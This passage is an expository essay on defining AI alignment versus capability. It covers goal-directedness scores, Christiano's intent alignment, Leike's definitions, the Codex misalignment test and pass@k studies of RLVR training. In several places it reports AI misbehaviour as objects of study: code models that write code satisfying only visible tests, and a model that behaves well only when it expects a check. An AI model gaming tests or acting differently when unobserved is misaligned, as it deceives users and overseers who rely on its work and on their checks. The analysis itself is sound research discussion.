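One remedy is to require the user to supply the set of goals as an input. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, do this for a related property, how far a system's behaviour looks like the pursuit of a goal. In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and then moves left or right. They predict how a mouse that wants the cheese would behave, allowing for any level of skill, and measure how much better that prediction fits the real mouse than a coin toss does. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two moves. One that goes to the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that moves at random scores 0.

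Suppose a mouse always goes left, wherever the cheese is. It finds the cheese half the time, so it scores 0 when cheese is the only candidate goal. If the user adds "being on the left" to the candidates, the same mouse scores 0.69. The score changes as much as the verdict on the mission statement did, but this misleads nobody, because MacDermott and colleagues define the score only relative to a stated goal or class of goals. A funder could likewise require applicants who claim an alignment gain to state the goal or class of goals they measured it against.

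### One mission statement and the practice of writing them

A mission statement favours one goal, or at most a few similar ones, but the practice of writing mission statements can help any founder with any goal. So a business school that teaches the practice is doing something different from a founder who uses it, even though both could describe their work as "mission statements".

In a simple example, four founders each run a company, each founder wants a different one of four products, and only these four goals count. Without mission statements, each founder's product makes up 25% of the successes at their own company, which is no better than chance. If all four companies adopt the first founder's statement, that founder's product rises to 60% of successes at every company and the other three products fall to 13.3% each, so the average across the four founders is still 25%. If each company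 instead adopts its own founder's statement, all four founders get 60%.

The range of control, which measures in bits how far the outcome depends on the goal, shows the same contrast. It is zero without statements and also when every company has the same statement, just as it was zero for the stuck heater. With separate statements, it is about 0.40 bits.

For any one of these founders, writing a mission statement is alignment work, and it provides the same 1.26 bits as in the earlier table. But the practice of writing mission statements also makes every goal easier to reach for whoever holds it, which counts as capability under the cost definition. The practice is therefore both alignment and capability, while imposing a single statement on everyone helps one founder and hurts three others. The commenter had something like this in mind when asking how much a tactic depends on the goal. A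 mission statement contains a particular goal, whereas a lesson on writing mission statements can be used for any goal. *ai alignment is a dangerously overloaded term* makes the same distinction for AI, where people can work on aimability without knowing much about which goals are worth aiming at.

### A written instruction and the skill of following instructions

An operator can direct a language model with a system prompt, a fixed text the model receives before each conversation. A system prompt that sets the model's task corresponds to a single mission statement, and the model's general skill at following instructions corresponds to the practice of using mission statements.

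The reference class matters for the prompt just as it did for the company. The model in the earlier example produces 800 competent summaries per 1,000 requests, and 200 of them have three sentences. Suppose the operator wants three sentences with the conclusion first, which 100 of those 200 have. The operator adds "Use three sentences" to the prompt, and the number of three-sentence summaries rises to 400, half of them with the conclusion first. The operator gets 200 good summaries instead of 100, a gain of one bit. The whole bit is alignment if any competent summary counts as a goal, because the model still produces 800 of them, but it is capability if only three-sentence summaries count. A company that sells a three-sentence summary service might reasonably use the second class and tell its customers that the product has become more capable.

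But the prompt only helps if the model acts on it. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) defines steerability as a model's capacity to adhere to a broad range of goals that users specify. A user can describe a persona in the system prompt, but training to be helpful and harmless makes models tend to act like one generic, accommodating assistant, and they often keep doing so when the user wants something else. A company's mission statement can similarly have no effect on anyone's work.

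*DIAL* (2026) provides separate controls for the instruction and the model's adherence to it. For example, a user might ask how vaccines work under the standing instruction "Keep it short", and a numerical setting determines how strongly the model follows that instruction. The proposed uses include parental controls and a company's own specifications. An operator can change the goal by rewriting the instruction, or raise the setting to make the model follow the same goal more firmly. A researcher who makes the setting work for new kinds of instruction improves the general skill, which every later operator can use.

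The foundation's applicants say they are also working on the general skill. The foundation can check this by testing the new model with requests for two sentences, then six, then a table or a letter. If only the three-sentence requests improve, the team has in effect trained one mission statement into the weights. If the other requests improve too, the method counts as alignment for each operator and also as a capability that all of them gain. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) describes instruction-following as a capability that post-training has increased, which agrees with the cost definition.

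### Rankings that survive a change of reference class

The verdict on a mission statement can go from mostly alignment to none, but a defender can argue that the definitions are still useful. On this view, they were meant to describe a spectrum, and they rank interventions along it once the reference class is fixed. If any product counts as a goal, the specific statement ranks first for alignment, followed by promotions tied to the founder's product and then the vague statement, with fast iteration and general promotions tied at zero. A founder with time for only one of these measures could use that ranking.

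The strength of this reply depends on how much the ranking of agents changes with the class. In theory it can change completely. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, studied the corresponding choice in Legg and Hutter's measure, the reference machine that fixes the weight of each environment. For any rule of behaviour that a computer could follow, such as always pressing the left button, they construct an environment that behaves normally while the agent obeys the rule and gives no further reward once the agent breaks it. If this environment has enough weight, a better agent has almost no reason to do anything except press left. By choosing the weights this way, they can bring the score of any such rule as close as they like to the maximum. They can also bring the score of AIXI, which is the top score when the weights match AIXI's own prior, as close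 as they like to the minimum. They conclude that the measure is entirely subjective.

But these choices are adversarial, and Leike and Hutter call one of their other constructions unnatural. *Universal Intelligence* acknowledges that changing the reference machine can change which of two agents ranks higher, but reports that the order of some simple agents was not very sensitive to natural choices. Both findings can be true, but nobody has established which machine is the natural one, and the investor and the clinics have different but equally natural reference classes.

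Some comparisons don't need that agreement. Suppose the specific statement triples the chance of every reading of it, including the founder's, and lowers the chance of every other product. For any selection of products that includes the founder's, the chance of success at some product in it can at most triple, so the founder's share of the successes cannot fall. Fast iteration doubles the chance of every product, which leaves that share unchanged. Under these assumptions, fast iteration cannot rank above the specific statement for alignment for any such selection, although the two tie under the narrow class.

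The comparison between fast iteration and the vague statement is less secure because it depends on which products count. The vague statement is ahead when any product counts. But suppose it raises the chance of success at some kind of clinic software from 0.08 to 0.16, while the founder's chance rises from 0.05 to 0.09. If only clinic software counts, the founder's share falls from 62.5% to about 56%, an alignment loss of 0.15 bits. This puts fast iteration ahead. The vague statement has helped the booking website proportionally more than the text-message system, a difference the clinics would notice but the investor might not.

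## Defining alignment by what a system is trying to do

The cost and nested-set definitions need a list of goals, and their results can change with the list. Paul Christiano's definition doesn't need one, because it concerns what a system is trying to do and leaves open whether it succeeds. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), Christiano compares an aligned AI to a human assistant who is trying as hard as possible to do what an employer wants. That assistant can still misunderstand an instruction, fail to foresee a side effect, or foresee it without realising that the employer would mind. Christiano attributes these failures to limits in knowledge and ability. He writes that teaching the assistant more about the employer would make the assistant better but not more aligned. On AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk research, he called this property "intent alignment".

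In one of Christiano's examples, an assistant buys apples because it thinks its operator likes them, but the operator prefers oranges. Christiano counts the assistant as aligned because it was trying to do what the operator wanted, and apples were its best guess. Philosophers call this the de dicto reading. On the de re reading, the assistant would have to aim at the thing the operator actually wants, which is oranges, so it would be misaligned. An assistant can make mistakes and still be aligned on the de dicto reading, but trying to do what its operator wants includes trying to find out what that is. When deciding whether to ask, the assistant will weigh the importance of the decision and its own confidence against the operator's annoyance at being asked.

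An operator also has goals that they don't want the system to pursue. The forum question *What term do people use for the definition of alignment* gives the example of an employer who wants good care for elderly parents but doesn't intend an employee to provide it. An employee who left work to look after them would serve one of the employer's goals without doing what the employer wanted.

Christiano calls his definition "extremely imprecise", partly because it is unclear how to apply words like "motive" to an AI system. He thinks it is a mistake to infer the motive from the training objective. Evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, yet few people are trying to have as many descendants as possible. Similarly, the foundation applicants' reward model may score three-sentence summaries highly, but that doesn't establish what the trained model is trying to do.

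### Motivation and competence, or definition and optimisation

A reader who replied to the post contrasted two ways of dividing the work of building a good AI system. The more established way separates definition from optimisation. Developers first specify the behaviour or objective they want, then build a system that achieves it. Christiano's definition suggests separating motivation from competence instead. Developers first get a system to try to do what its operator wants, then make it capable enough to succeed.

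The reader preferred the second division, mainly because it puts the most urgent difficulty into one part. A system that is trying to help will make mistakes, but it seems much less likely to cause a catastrophe than one pursuing something else. We can also easily imagine a person who sincerely wants to help, whereas nobody can write down a complete definition of what we value. A slightly wrong definition can lead to terrible results once a powerful system optimises it. The same may not be true of a slightly wrong motive, though the reader admitted that this depends on what "slightly" means. The main disadvantage is that motivation has no mathematical theory comparable to the one for definition and optimisation, in which an agent maximises the expected value of a stated function.

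The two divisions can place the same failure in different parts of a system. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's goals from behaviour by looking for a reward function that would explain the person's choices. Suppose a family prefers oranges but buys apples every week because the local shop has no oranges. A shopping assistant using this technique infers a reward for apples and orders them punctually at the best price. Under the first division, the definition is at fault, because the assistant is optimising the wrong objective extremely well. Under the second, this may be a failure of competence, if the assistant is trying to give the family what they want but is mistaken about what that is.

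A critic of intent alignment used this technique to ask where being wrong about the user's wishes ends and optimising something unrelated begins. The de dicto reading suggests drawing the line by changing what the assistant knows and watching what it does. Before the family mentions that they prefer oranges, both kinds of assistant order apples. If the assistant switches once it learns this, apples were only its guess about their wishes. If it keeps ordering apples because its reward for them is fixed, apples were its aim all along.

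A system can also have the wrong motivation even when its objective was defined correctly. Suppose developers correctly reward a warehouse robot for fetching the parcel named on each order, but every such parcel in training happens to have a red label, and the robot learns to fetch parcels with red labels. The definition was correct, but the optimisation failed because training didn't produce a system that pursues the stated objective. This is still a failure of motivation, and the robot may be very competent at fetching red-labelled parcels. So a funder can't assume that a project said to "solve the definition problem" also solves the motivation problem.

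Systems made of several parts are harder to classify under either division. One critic imagined a perfect imitation of a well-meaning person that can consult a far more capable question-answering system. The imitation carelessly asks a question that leads the second system to pursue a harmful plan. The imitation didn't intend this, so it looks incompetent, but the combined system is no longer trying to do what the operator wants. Christiano answered that the combined system is not aligned in situations where the person would ask such questions. This is reasonable, but it makes alignment depend on the situation, so a claim to have aligned a model should specify the situations as well as the operator.

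The same critic had a more practical worry that if alignment covers only motives, some serious problems will be classed as "competence", where they may sound less important. For instance, a well-meaning AI could persuade its operator of a false moral argument, or fail to protect the operator from manipulation by other AIs. Christiano agreed that nobody should use a definition to settle research priorities, and withdrew a remark in his post that came close to doing so. The foundation can therefore use intent alignment to identify what kind of problem a project addresses, but not to judge how urgent the problem is.

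### What a system could do and what it does

In *What is the alignment problem?*, Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, defines a system as capable if it could do the intended task, and as aligned if it does the task as well as it could. Any failure at the task must then come from a lack of capability, a lack of alignment or both. The intended task includes requirements the user never states, such as not making facts up, so a summary containing an invented statistic would be a failure.

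His everyday examples of misalignment include a computer that restarts without saving your file and an advertisement that plays before a music video. The computer could obviously have saved the file, but other cases are less clear. When a customer-service representative doesn't answer a question, the caller can't easily tell whether the representative doesn't know the answer or the employer has forbidden them to give it. The table extends this example to all four combinations of alignment and capability, and adds a summarising model for comparison. The caller and the model's user are the operators here.

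| Could do the task? | Does it as well as it could? | Representative asked about a refund | Model asked for a three-sentence summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Knows the rule and explains it | Writes a good summary in three sentences |
| Yes | No | Knows the rule but, on the employer's orders, withholds it | Writes five sentences, though it can write three |
| No | Yes | Doesn't know the rule, admits it and passes on what little they do know | Can't count sentences, but gets as close to three as it can |
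| No | No | Doesn't know the rule and talks about a special offer instead | Can't count sentences, and writes ten when it could have got closer |

A reader of Leike's post objected that every system in his examples is aligned with somebody. For example, the representative in the second row is doing just what the employer wants, and belongs in the first row if the employer counts as the operator.

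The third row includes some odd cases. A pocket calculator can't write a summary, so when asked for one it does as well as it can and is perfectly aligned by Leike's wording. Calling a system aligned is informative only if it could have done worse. Christiano anticipates cases like the calculator's, noting that it may not be meaningful to ask whether an assistant is aligned with someone it can't recognise.

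Leike's pair also differs from Christiano's definition in judging what the system does, whatever its motive. One way to put his notion of alignment into numbers, though he doesn't do so himself, is as a shortfall:

alignment shortfall = the best result the system could achieve − the result it does achieve

Suppose a model is capable of solving 40 out of 100 programming problems but solves only 35. After more pretraining, it is capable of solving 70 but solves only 50. The model is more useful, but the shortfall has grown from 5 problems to 20. Capability research can therefore make a model less aligned in Leike's sense while making it more useful. By Christiano's definition, the model may be just as aligned as before, because it may still be trying to do the same thing.

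### The Codex test

Leike writes that showing a system is misaligned requires proving that it could have done the task, which is generally very hard. As an example of such an analysis, he points to *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen et al., 2021), the paper on Codex, a model that OpenAI made by fine-tuning a language model on public code. The paper gives a two-part test.

The first part concerns capability. A model is capable of a task if it has the capacity to do it, including a latent capacity that it doesn't show by default. Chen and colleagues accept two kinds of evidence for this. One is that someone can get the model to do the task by rewording the prompt, by fine-tuning it on far less data than pretraining used, or by another technique that draws out an ability without adding one. Separate experiments are needed to establish whether a technique draws out an ability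 or adds one. The other kind of evidence is that the model can do another task that requires the ability to do the original task.

The second part concerns intent. A model is intent-misaligned if it produces output B where the user would prefer output A, and two further things are true:

1. The model is capable of producing A.
2. The model is capable of distinguishing situations where the user wants A from situations where the user wants B.

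Chen and colleagues offer these as sufficient conditions, so a model that doesn't meet them could still be misaligned in some other way. The second condition matters a great deal for the foundation's grant. If the team's current model can write three sentences but can't tell a request for three from a request for five, it doesn't meet that condition, so it doesn't count as misaligned under this test.

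They then tested Codex itself with 158 short programming problems, each with a written description and automatic checks. For 30 of them, they wrote a solution with a subtle bug. One of these solutions is a function that should list the planets between any two that the user names. It works if the user names the planet closer to the sun first, but for "Earth, Mercury" it returns nothing when it should return Venus. Before each new problem, the researchers showed Codex three other problems with correct solutions, three with buggy solutions, or none. In some runs they also inserted an instruction to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs.

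Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap was larger for bigger models. The instruction helped a little but didn't close the gap. Chen and colleagues concluded that Codex was misaligned, because its results after correct examples showed that it was capable of better work. In their view, a model trained to predict the next token is better described as trying to continue the prompt than as trying to help, and more buggy code is a plausible continuation of a buggy prompt.

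The evidence is good for the first condition but weaker for the second. Chen and colleagues assume that a little fine-tuning would have taught Codex to recognise the instruction to write correct code, and infer from this that Codex could tell which kind of code the user wanted. The assumption is plausible, but they report no test of it.

"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" also considers a rival explanation, that buggy examples might be so unlike the training data that the model can't write good code after seeing them. That would be a failure of robustness rather than alignment. The paper considers this unlikely to be a large factor because the bugs were of ordinary kinds, such as single-character typos and off-by-one errors, which are common in public code.

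A later experiment shows that the location of the bug matters. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) tested four other models on finishing half-written functions. On one set of problems, the chance that a single attempt was correct was between 41.1% and 54.9% when the first half was sound, and between 0.5% and 3.1% when it contained a potential bug. Most of this drop is weak evidence about alignment, because a sound first half already contains much of the solution. A fairer comparison is with attempts that started from nothing, which succeeded 3.9% to 9.3% of the time. The models would have done better by ignoring the buggy code, so a small part of the failure does meet the first condition. Some of the rest looks like inability. The paper suggests that a model might recognise a potential bug and change its output considerably but still fail, because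 good code rarely contains examples of working around one. Codex's task was easier because the bugs were in other functions, so it had nothing to repair.

Codex is now mostly of historical interest as an example, because developers have since trained models heavily to follow instructions, but the problem persists in a different form. *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025) describes a tension in code models between the incentive to perform well, which comes from pretraining, and the constraints that alignment methods impose. This tension can lead models to exploit signals in the context against the user's intentions. For example, a model that can see the tests its code must pass might write code that satisfies those tests and does nothing else. By the Codex test, this is misalignment if the model could have written a real solution and could tell that the user wanted one.

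### The chess objection

A sceptic used chess to argue that the distinction between alignment and capability fails. If alignment means getting a system to do what its programmers intend, and the programmers of a chess program intend it to win, then a program that wins more often is both more capable and better aligned. Every improvement in ability at an intended task would then count as an improvement in alignment.

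This is a good objection to definitions that count results. Under the nested-set definition, anything that makes the operator's goal more likely could count as alignment, and the decomposition into two factors was needed to limit what counts. In the same discussion, someone gave a simpler reply for intent alignment. A weak program that searches for winning moves is already trying to win, and a stronger one is trying to do the same, so the improvement is entirely in competence. If the program's score were reversed, it would still be trying to lose, however well it searched.

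The sceptic also pointed out that GPT-4's answers fit users' intentions better than GPT-3's, and attributed this mainly to more computing power. If so, better hardware seems to have improved alignment. The same reply answers part of this objection, because a correct answer fits the user's intention better than a wrong one even if both models were trying equally hard. But some of the improvement probably comes from better understanding of what users are asking for, and the reply is less convincing for that part.

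Suppose the operator is a father who wants a chess program to teach his daughter to play. It should be hard enough to beat that she has to think, and it should ease off when she is getting discouraged. A program that crushes her every time is not doing what he wants, but by Christiano's definition it is still aligned if it is trying to. If the program has no notion of discouragement, though, it can't be trying to avoid it. If its developers then teach it to recognise discouragement from her moves and the time she takes over them, by Christiano's wording they have increased its knowledge and not its alignment, even though the program couldn't have had the right aim without that knowledge.

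Understanding the operator is therefore a skill, but a system also needs some minimum of it to have the motive at all. Christiano's separation of motive from skill works well above that minimum. A program that knows what discouragement is but sometimes misses the signs is trying to teach and falling short. Below the minimum, there may be no fact about whether the program is trying to do what the father wants.

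The Codex test draws the boundary differently. If the program can't distinguish a discouraged child from a contented one, it fails the second condition, so the test doesn't classify it as misaligned. If it later learns to distinguish them, and could ease off, but still beats her heavily, it meets both conditions and counts as misaligned, even though its moves haven't changed. The developers have done useful work, since it may now be easy to train the program to act on the difference. But a funder who counted misaligned behaviours before and after would conclude that they had made things worse.

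The foundation can therefore look at how the team's current model responds to different requests. If its summaries are the same whether users ask for three sentences or six, and no amount of prompting gets it to tell the two requests apart, the new method is probably teaching it to understand the request, which is competence. If the model can already say how many sentences the user wants but still writes five, the method is changing what it tries to do. A single method could well do both, and the final summaries would look the same.

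### Same outputs, different verdicts

The definitions based on outcomes don't distinguish which of these happened. Of the 800 competent summaries that the team's current model writes, 600 have the wrong length. Suppose the model was trying to get the length right and miscounted each time. Under Christiano's definition, the model is aligned, and teaching it to count would be capability work. The nested-set definition counts the entire 2-bit gain from that teaching as alignment, because the operator's share of the successes rises from 25% to 100% while the number of competent summaries stays the same. If the 600 came from habit instead and the team broke the habit, the nested-set definition would give the same result, and Christiano's definition would also count the change as alignment.

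| Model | Christiano's definition | Leike's pair | Nested-set definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries for three sentences but miscounts and writes five | Aligned, lacks a skill | Aligned, not capable | Capable, poorly aligned |
| Can write three but writes five out of habit | Misaligned | Capable, misaligned | Capable, poorly aligned |
| Always tries for three but rarely writes a competent summary | Aligned, lacks a skill | Aligned, not capable | Of little use to the operator, though its few successes are the right ones |

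The model in the last row has the right motive but is incompetent. Suppose it writes only 40 competent summaries in 1,000. Before the team corrected its motives, 10 of the competent summaries had three sentences, and now all 40 do. The operator gets 30 more good summaries, so the correction counts for very little under Flint's original wording, which looks at how much probability moves to the operator's goal. In a model that writes 800 competent summaries in 1,000, the same correction would raise the number of good ones from 200 to 800. Both corrections quadruple the number of good summaries, a change of 2 bits, so measuring in bits is closer to Christiano's view that the motive has changed equally in both models. A company choosing which model to buy would care about how many good summaries the correction adds, 30 or 600. Someone who expects the weak model's successors to be very powerful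 might care more about the motive, if there is reason to think later training will preserve it.

Outcome-based definitions are practical because the foundation can apply them by counting summaries, but they cover only the situations in which somebody counted. A model that writes three sentences because it expects a check, and would do something else without one, scores perfectly under both the nested-set definition and Leike's pair on every request the foundation sends. Intent alignment at least describes what is wrong with that model, but to detect it the foundation would need other evidence, such as the model's answers when it has no reason to expect a check.

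## When training adds an ability and when it brings one out

Leike's pair of definitions and the Codex test both compare what a model does with what it could do, so applying either requires a way to establish the latter. What a model could do before training also affects how we describe a lot of training. Training brings out a latent ability when the model could already solve a kind of problem and now does so more often, and it adds an ability when the model couldn't solve such problems before.

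### Succeeding when it tries

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt an old idea from philosophy, that people can do something if they would succeed if they tried. On their conditional analysis, a model can do a task if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it tries. These conditions include the prompt and the procedure for picking each next token. Success under one set is enough, just as someone who can spot a forged vase keeps that ability when the lighting is poor.

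They use "trying" in a thin sense. A model is trying to do a task if its output is best explained as directed at that task. Their proposed behavioural test is whether the output changes when someone alters the input in a way that matters to the task, and stays the same when the alteration doesn't matter. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 whatever the question, then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is correct, but the model would also answer 57 to 24 + 34, so it isn't trying to add.

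To evaluate an ability, a tester asks many questions under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that weren't attempts, and counts the successes among the rest. If only a few outputs were attempts, the result is weak evidence.

The foundation could apply this to the summaries of the wrong length. If a model writes five sentences when asked for three and eight when asked for six, however the user words the request, it is trying to match the number but miscounting. If it writes five in both cases, it isn't trying to match the number.

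Harding and Sharadin require reliability in order to rule out cases like an imaginary model that ignores its input and picks every token at random. This model has some chance of producing any text, including a correct proof of a hard theorem, but it would be absurd to say it can prove theorems.

An ability that training suppresses completely is a difficult case for the analysis. Suppose a model never attempts hate speech, whatever the prompt. It may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but most people would say that training had removed the ability. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge the problem and suggest amending the analysis to require that the model have some practically available action by which it would succeed. They measure availability by how probable the action is. Under this amendment, training can remove an ability just by making the successful outputs very improbable.

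### How much help an ability may need

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability as a measurable behaviour on which a model scores well above a baseline on average, across a range of questions and prompts, even when the wording changes slightly. The capability is latent if prompting or steering (altering the model's internal activity while it runs) can elicit it, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it.

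Suppose a model writes bad sonnets under every prompt anyone tries, but good ones after fine-tuning on 200 examples. Under this definition, the model lacked the ability before fine-tuning, but under the Codex test it already had it, provided that the fine-tuning drew out the ability and didn't add it. Harding and Sharadin take a middle position. They regard the fine-tuned model as a new model, but they accept fine-tuning that takes few resources as indirect evidence that the old one already had the ability. They also suggest measuring how hard an ability is to elicit by the computing power required. This seems the most useful of the three approaches, since the foundation could report a quantity instead of a yes or no.

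Harding and Sharadin think RLHF leaves most abilities intact and changes how often a model tries to use them. RLHF makes few changes relative to pretraining and penalises drift from the earlier model, and a little more fine-tuning can undo its effects. On their view, a model trained with RLHF to avoid hate speech can still write it but rarely tries to.

### Training against an automatic checker

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, resembles RLHF but replaces the reward model with an automatic check. For a maths problem, the check compares the model's final answer with the known one. For a programming problem, it runs the model's code against a set of tests. An answer that passes earns a reward of 1, and any other answer earns 0.

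In a common version called GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to each problem. Each answer then gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − the group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If two answers out of eight pass, the average reward is 0.25, so each passing answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt fails all eight about two times in three.

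RLVR therefore has to start from correct answers that the model already sometimes produces. Researchers disagree about whether it only makes those answers more frequent or also enables the model to solve problems it could not solve before.

### Counting successes in k attempts

To investigate, researchers give a model many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each answer is correct with probability p, independently of the others, then

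pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers usually use an estimator from the Codex paper. They sample n answers, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of possible selections of k answers that contain no correct one. With 2 correct answers out of 10, for example, 56 of the 120 possible selections of three contain no correct answer, so the estimate of pass@3 is 53%. Putting the observed success rate of 0.2 into the first formula would give 49%, and this shortcut is too low on average. Researchers then average the estimates over all the problems in a benchmark.

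Pass@1 and pass@100 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a base model has a 0.05 chance per attempt of solving each of ten problems. After RLVR, it has a 0.8 chance per attempt of solving each of six of them and never solves the other four.

| Attempts allowed | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 48% |
| 10 | 40% | 60% |
| 18 | 60.3% | 60% |
| 100 | 99% | 60% |

With one attempt, the trained model is nearly ten times as good as the base model. The base model overtakes it at 18 attempts and solves almost everything with 100.

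*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts problems by the model's chance of solving them, which shows the effect of training more directly. Problems below a tiny threshold ε are practically impossible for the model, those above a higher threshold δ are reliably solvable, and those in between are at the frontier of its learning. If δ is 0.5, the training in the example turned ten frontier problems into six reliable ones and four impossible ones. But if δ were 0.04, the base model would already count as able to solve all ten, and the training would only have removed its ability to solve four of them.

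### Where base models overtake trained ones

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a milder version of this pattern in real models, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and problems with images. For mathematics, they mainly used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, along with LLaMA-3.1-8B. They tested these on six benchmarks, ranging from school word problems to AIME24, a set of 30 competition questions, and drew between 128 and 1,024 answers to each question.

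With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better, but the base models overtook them when the number of attempts, k, reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9% at k = 128. On AIME24, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which were among those 23.

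The researchers also tracked a 7-billion-parameter model through GRPO training. The table shows its percentage scores on the training problems and on similar problems left out of training.

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, unseen problems | Pass@256, unseen problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
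| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On unseen problems, the first 150 steps raised pass@1 by about 15 points and lowered pass@256 by less than one point. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by only 3 more points and lowered pass@256 by more than 4, so stopping after the first 150 would have kept most of the gain and avoided most of the loss.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the reasoning ability of current RLVR models is bounded by that of their base models. Part of their evidence is that a base model gives high probability to solutions written by its trained version, although they checked this on only two problems. Their data also contain some exceptions. On the MATH500 benchmark, all six training algorithms they compared scored slightly higher than the base model at k = 256 (96.4% to 97.4%, against 96.2%). In one block of programming problems that they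 list individually, the trained model solved one that the base model hadn't, though it failed four that the base model had solved.

Distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger one, gave a different result. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its base model on pass@k at every k tested. By this measure, training can therefore add solutions, at least when they come from outside the model.

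### Problems gained and problems lost

An average can stay level while a model gains some problems and loses others. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, therefore compared models question by question, counting a question as solved if at least one sampled answer passed. They allowed between 256 and 16,384 answers per question, depending on the comparison. These are four of the eight models they tested:

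| Trained model | Solved before and after | Newly solved | No longer solved | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Nemotron-1-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-0425-1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Losses exceeded gains for all eight models, though in most cases both were small compared with the number of questions that stayed solved. ProRL is the most interesting case because its developers designed it for unusually long training and argued that such training expands what a model can solve. On one graph-colouring task, an earlier version of ProRL solved 96% of questions with one attempt, compared with 12% for its base model, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a leg-counting task, it rose from 28% with one attempt to 30% with 1,024, while the base model rose from 4% to 40%. On three other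 puzzle tasks, it still led at the largest number of attempts tested, which is the study's best evidence that training expanded what the model could solve.

Wu and colleagues also trained the same 7-billion-parameter model in two ways on the same data. One copy learned from written solutions and the other through DAPO, a variant of GRPO. With one attempt per problem on Minerva, the DAPO copy solved 41% and the other copy 36%. With 256 attempts, the copy trained on written solutions solved 67%, the base model 63% and the DAPO copy 55%. So the data allowed broader coverage than DAPO achieved.

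Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, argue that both sides are partly right because training has two stages. The expected push on an option depends on how often the model already chooses it. In a simplified form, with rewards measured against the average,

expected push ∝ probability of the option × (its reward − average reward)

Suppose a model uses a common approach 50% of the time and earns an average reward of 0.5 with it, uses a rare approach 1% of the time and earns 1, and uses a hopeless approach the other 49% of the time and earns nothing. The average reward is 0.26, so the push is 0.12 for the common approach and only 0.007 for the rare one, and training favours the common approach at first. But once the model uses the common approach 98.5% of the time and the hopeless one 0.5%, the average reward is slightly above 0.5. The common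 approach now earns less than average, so the model begins to use it less and the rare one more. Yao and colleagues call these stages exploitation and exploration, and expect a model's coverage to shrink in the first and perhaps grow in the second.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for the two stages comes mainly from a toy model with three options. The explanation also requires the rare approach to receive more reward than the common one. If the common approach always produces a passing answer, the rare one has no advantage and may never recover. The model also has to sample the rare approach at least occasionally, or training can't reward it.

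Longer training doesn't always help in practice either. When Wu and colleagues followed a 1.5-billion-parameter model through 300 steps of DAPO, its pass@256 on an Olympiad benchmark fell from 88% to about 80%. On two other benchmarks, coverage rose slightly partway through and finished below where it began, the reverse of the order the two-stage account predicts. ProRL's much longer training also lost more questions than it gained, which weakens the objection that 300 steps are too few to reach the second stage.

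Experiments by Yao and colleagues suggest that the details of the training algorithm matter at least as much as how long training lasts. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with ordinary GRPO and with a variant that learns only from answers scoring below their group's average. Each cell gives pass@1, then pass@256, in per cent.

| Benchmark | Base model | GRPO | GRPO, below-average answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
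| AMC 2023 | 40.4 / 97.5 | 60.4 / 97.5 | 59.2 / 100 |
| AIME 2024 | 13.6 / 66.7 | 22.6 / 73.3 | 23.6 / 73.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 6.4 / 46.7 | 9.2 / 46.7 | 9.5 / 66.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | 28.1 / 100 | 40.1 / 90.6 | 38.5 / 100 |

Ordinary GRPO lost coverage only on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge outside its training material. The variant lost none, and it gained 20 points on AIME 2025, though that is only six of the test's 30 questions. The narrowing that Yue and colleagues observed is therefore common, but rewarding correct answers does not always cause it. These experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about larger models trained with much more RLVR.

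### Four verdicts on the same training

Suppose a second team asks the foundation to classify the training in the ten-problem example. If capability is the range of solutions a model can reach, the training reduced it, because the model can no longer solve four of the problems.

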